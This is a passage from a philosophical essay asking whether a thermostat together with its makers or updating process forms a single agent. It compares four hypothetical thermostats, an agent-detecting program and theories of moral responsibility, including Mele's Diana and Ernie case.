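2. **The parts serve a common goal.** Otherwise the four tennis players would be one agent.
3. **Control continues.** Whatever can change the policy can still do so, and the change reaches this product, not just later ones.
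4. **The whole stands out from its surroundings.** There is some reason to include these parts and leave others out, apart from an observer's convenience.

The fourth condition is weaker than the individuality condition of Barandiaran and colleagues, since it doesn't require a system to build or repair itself. Even together, the four conditions don't prove that something is one agent, so they are more useful for ruling composites out. Two friends rowing a boat across a lake seem to meet all four for an afternoon, but they are still two people. List and Pettit likewise don't think that every joint action creates a group agent.

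### Four thermostats

Suppose someone swaps the heater for a cooler in four houses, each with a different kind of thermostat. The designers of the first thermostat are dead. The maker of the second hears complaints and redesigns next year's model. The maker of the third monitors it over the internet and sends it updates. The fourth tracks how the device it controls changes the temperature and adjusts its own rule.

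In the earlier model with invented numbers, "on when cold" averages −1.5 with a cooler, and the right rule averages −0.5. The last row of the table assumes that the third thermostat's maker takes three days to send a new rule and that the fourth thermostat needs an hour to find one.

| | Designers dead | Next year's model redesigned | Monitored and updated | Tunes its own rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
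| Thermostat with its creation process passes the causal test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Results return to whatever can change the policy | No | Slowly, as complaints | Yes | Yes, within the device |
| Control of this thermostat continues | No | No | Yes | Yes, within the device |
| Average score in the first 30 days | −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.6 | −0.5 |

All four composites pass the causal test, even the first thermostat, whose designers are dead. But dead designers can't receive information or change anything, so that composite fails two of the conditions of unity outright. Similarly, a man chooses the terms of his will for their effects and would have chosen others if his family had been different, and the will still determines who gets his house after he dies. When we say that he left the house to his niece, we mean something he did while he was alive, not something he and the document are doing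 together now.

The second maker learns from results, but the thermostat that produced them stays as it was. If the maker also replaces the old thermostats with new ones, there is a stronger case for treating maker and thermostat as one agent, because what the maker learns then changes how the room is heated. Replacing the part that went wrong can still count as an agent adapting, since our bodies replace skin cells all the time. A better reason for doubt is that a body's cells depend on the rest of the body from minute to minute, whereas the thermostat and its maker can do without each other between recalls.

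The strongest case is the third thermostat, which sends the firm the room's temperature and the position of its switch every few minutes. A technician notices that the room gets colder whenever the device is on, so she sends a new rule, and the same thermostat now runs the cooler correctly. What the thermostat detects is now combined with what the firm knows about coolers, as it must be in a group agent. If the technician changes her mind about the rule, the room's temperature changes too, so she plays an active causal role, as Otto's notebook does.

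The other two conditions cause more trouble. The firm might let the room drop to 17 degrees when the householder wants 20, because a power company pays it to cut electricity use at busy times. The thermostat and the firm then have a common goal that isn't the householder's. It is also unclear what the whole includes. If the technician looks after 50,000 thermostats, either she belongs to 50,000 agents or there is one agent spread across 50,000 houses. The second description makes more sense, because a fault she finds in one house may lead to an update for all of them. But each thermostat is then a small part of something much bigger than "the thermostat with its maker".

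We could still describe the technician as a person using a remote-controlled tool, much as a crane driver operates a crane by watching the load and correcting its path. That description is less natural if a program does the technician's job, reading the temperatures and sending new rules with nobody watching. The thermostat and the program then form a single control system with parts in two buildings. Moving the program into the thermostat would turn the third thermostat into the fourth, and the system would work in much the same way.

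So a composite is most plausible when whatever can change the thermostat's policy is still connected to the thermostat and still changing that policy. This composite consists of the thermostat and the updating program, and what was adaptation by redesign is now adaptation in use. The engineers who wrote the program are not part of it, since they may have left the firm and are no more involved in running the house than the dead designers of the first thermostat.

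The fourth thermostat doesn't need a composite at all. It gets the results of its own actions and changes its own rule, and it would do so if its makers were dead. Chai and Railton describe seven capacities that agents have to different degrees:

- representing the environment;
- having goals;
- forming expectations;
- making decisions;
- planning;
- learning when results differ from expectations;
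- doing all this without outside control.

They place a motion-sensitive light switch near the bottom of the range, but see little reason to deny that a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a room's layout is a limited kind of agent. The fourth thermostat is similar to the vacuum cleaner. Barandiaran and colleagues would still exclude it, because its owner sets its target and it does nothing to maintain itself. Adding the thermostat's makers to the system doesn't help settle this disagreement.

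However, a product's independence from its makers has limits. If someone connects the fourth thermostat to a humidifier, no rule will give the right temperature. The owner might want it to control humidity instead, but it has no humidity sensor, so only a redesign would help. A product can handle some changes without its maker but not others, so we have to specify which changes we mean when we ask whether it needs its maker.

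### An object that lasts for decades

If a process can be an object extended in time, as Leventov allowed, then even the first thermostat and its dead designers could be one thing. Such an object has early and late parts, just as a table has a left and a right half. This one would begin with the engineers' first sketches, continue through manufacturing, and end when somebody throws the thermostat away. The engineers would still be part of it after their deaths, as a woman's childhood is still part of her life after it ends.

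The comparison with a life also helps explain why he expected readers to resist calling such an object an agent. A woman's childhood led to her old age, but so did her parents' lives, which are not parts of her. Her childhood is connected to the rest of her life partly because memories and habits pass from one stage to the next, along with the ability to revise them. At sixty she can give up a rule she adopted at twenty. In the composite of thermostat and designers, the designers pass the finished rule to the thermostat but not the ability to revise it.

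The composites would also overlap in odd ways. If one engineer designed a thermostat, a toaster and a burglar alarm, part of her life would belong to three objects extended in time. Objects can share parts without any problem, as two roads share a crossroads. But if these objects are agents, she is part of three agents other than herself, each with different goals.

In a later discussion, Leventov gave another reason to include the creation process. He suggested that an agent uses its own model of the world to act, and that it should store, use and maintain that model within its own boundary. If some of this happens outside, he wrote, we should widen the boundary, as in the example of the thermostat with its creation process. He called the idea of having one's own model the shakiest part of his account.

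One objection is that keeping a model accurate usually depends on much that lies outside the model. A student relies on notebooks, computers and teachers to keep her knowledge up to date. A telescope gives an accurate picture of a star only if the space between them stays clear. If we always widened a system's boundary to include whatever keeps its model accurate, the student's teachers would be part of the student, and the telescope would include trillions of miles of empty space.

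Leventov's rule also supports a different composite from the one Leventov used as an example. Maintaining a model happens while the model is in use. The first thermostat's designers built their understanding of heaters into it, but nobody corrects that understanding now, so a wider boundary would not include any maintenance. The rule fits the third thermostat, where the technician corrects what the system assumes about the device.

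### A program that merges agents

We might avoid arguing about boundaries by letting a computer find them. One experimental program looks for agents in recordings of a simulated world, without labels showing which variables belong together. It discards variables that hardly change and groups the rest by how much information they carry about one another. It then checks whether each group has a boundary called a *Markov blanket*. This is a set of inputs and outputs such that someone who knew them would learn nothing more about the outside by looking at the inside. Real boundaries don't meet this standard perfectly, so the program allows small deviations. If the groups fail the check, it tries again with fewer, larger groups.

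The program's author tested it on simple simulated controllers in a shared environment. When the controllers interacted or used the same resources, the program quickly joined them into one agent, which the author thought made sense because they weren't causally independent. The program would also treat solar panels in different places as one agent if they all responded to sunlight in the same way. The causal algorithms' mistake with a human and a robot that share a utility has a different cause, because this program can merge parts that don't share a goal.

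If the program worked the same way on our four houses, it would not find the composite that Kenton and colleagues describe. A recording that started after the thermostat was installed would contain no data about its designers. The program might merge the thermostat with a householder who keeps turning the dial, and it might treat a street of identical thermostats as one agent because they respond to the same weather. It would probably misplace a technician who sends an update twice a year, because it needs many observations to classify variables that rarely change.

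These results show that interaction is weak evidence that two things are a single agent. Two people having an argument influence each other constantly, so a program that merges whatever interacts would tend to treat them as one agent for as long as they argued. The program's author noted that experimenting on the simulation, as Kenton and colleagues propose, could reveal its causal structure. That would separate parts that influence each other from parts that merely behave alike, but someone would still have to decide how much influence makes two parts a single agent.

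### Who answers for a cold flat

Suppose an installer replaces the heater in an old man's flat with a cooler and, without checking the existing thermostat, connects the cooler to it. The man sets the dial to 20 and goes to bed on a January night. By morning he is so cold that he has to go to hospital.

The composite in *Discovering Agents* is a poor guide to who is responsible. It consists of the thermostat and whatever determined its policy, which includes the engineers and the old man, who set the dial and was also the victim. It leaves out the installer, whom most of us would blame, because he changed the device but not its policy.

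Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, kept the parties separate in *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006). She argued that when someone acts with a computer system, the intentionality of the designer, the system and the user are all involved. The system's intentionality is its tendency to respond to certain inputs with certain behaviour. The designer gives it this tendency, and the user makes use of it. Johnson thought that a computer system can't be a moral agent because it has no intentions of its own to act, but she didn't regard it as morally neutral, since what designers build into it affects what people do with it. On this view, the thermostat contributed to the harm, but only people can be to blame for it, and we can ask each of them what they knew and could have done.

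The anthropologist F. Allan Hanson took nearly the opposite approach in *Beyond the Skin Bag* (2009). He started from the idea that responsibility for an act lies with whatever carried it out. When people and things carry out an act together, he held, they are jointly responsible for it as a whole, which he called an extended agency. For cooling the flat, this would include the thermostat, the cooler and the installer, whom the causal composite leaves out.

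Hanson's approach has an advantage when a harm results from several small failings. The thermostat's label may have been hard to read, the installer may have been in a hurry, and the landlord may have bought the cheapest cooler. If we blame only the installer, the same thing could happen in the next flat. But an extended agency can't explain itself, pay compensation or decide to be more careful, although its human members and any firms among them can. List and Pettit argue that a group is fit to be held responsible only if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options, and controls which one it takes. A thermostat firm may meet these requirements, but a thermostat and its dead designers don't.

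One can also accept that a composite is an agent without holding it responsible for what it does. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, applies Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency to a person using a device, when the two continually affect each other. She concludes that the person and the device together are an agent, although she admits that only the person does what the conditions require. Intention and responsibility still belong to the person alone. This avoids blaming devices, but it also means that we can't determine who is responsible for an action just by identifying a composite agent.

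The differences between the four thermostats matter more. If the flat has the first kind, the designers can't be blamed, and we would consider the responsibility of the installer and the landlord. A firm that makes the second kind may have had complaints about coolers, which would have given it a reason to warn its customers. A firm that monitors the third kind received readings all night showing the flat getting colder, and it could have turned the cooler off. With the fourth kind, we would want to know whether the maker had tested how the thermostat learns and how cold a room could get while it was learning. Calling the thermostat and its creation process one agent in each case would hide these differences.

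Treating the third firm and its thermostats as one agent would stop the firm from saying that the thermostat cooled the flat and the firm did nothing. But we don't need a composite agent for this. We can hold an employer responsible for what its staff do at work without thinking that the employer and the staff are the same person, and we could hold the firm responsible for its thermostats in a similar way.

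Responsibility is harder to divide when the product can make decisions as well as its maker can. The philosopher Alfred Mele imagined such a case in *Free Will and Luck* (2006). A goddess, Diana, lives in a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. She wants a certain event to occur in thirty years, so she assembles a zygote atom by atom and places it in a woman, Mary. Diana has worked out that the zygote will become a man called Ernie, who will think carefully, decide on the action that brings about the event, and carry it out.

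Mele used the case to set out an argument that he did not himself fully endorse.

1. Because of how Diana produced his zygote, Ernie does not act freely and is not morally responsible for anything he does.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, there is no significant difference between how Ernie's zygote came to exist and how an ordinary zygote comes to exist in a deterministic universe.
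3. So nobody in a deterministic universe acts freely or is morally responsible.

People who think responsibility is compatible with determinism usually reject the first step. Ernie reasons about what to do, wants what he wants for ordinary reasons, and would often act differently if he learned something new. They argue that if we hold other people responsible for decisions made this way, we should hold Ernie responsible too.

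Diana and Ernie together pass the causal test, because Diana would have made a different zygote if she had expected Ernie's action to have a different effect. Ernie also passes it alone. Suppose the event Diana wanted is a theft. One might think that only Diana is to blame, only Ernie, or both. If they were a single agent, we could say only that that agent was to blame or that it wasn't.
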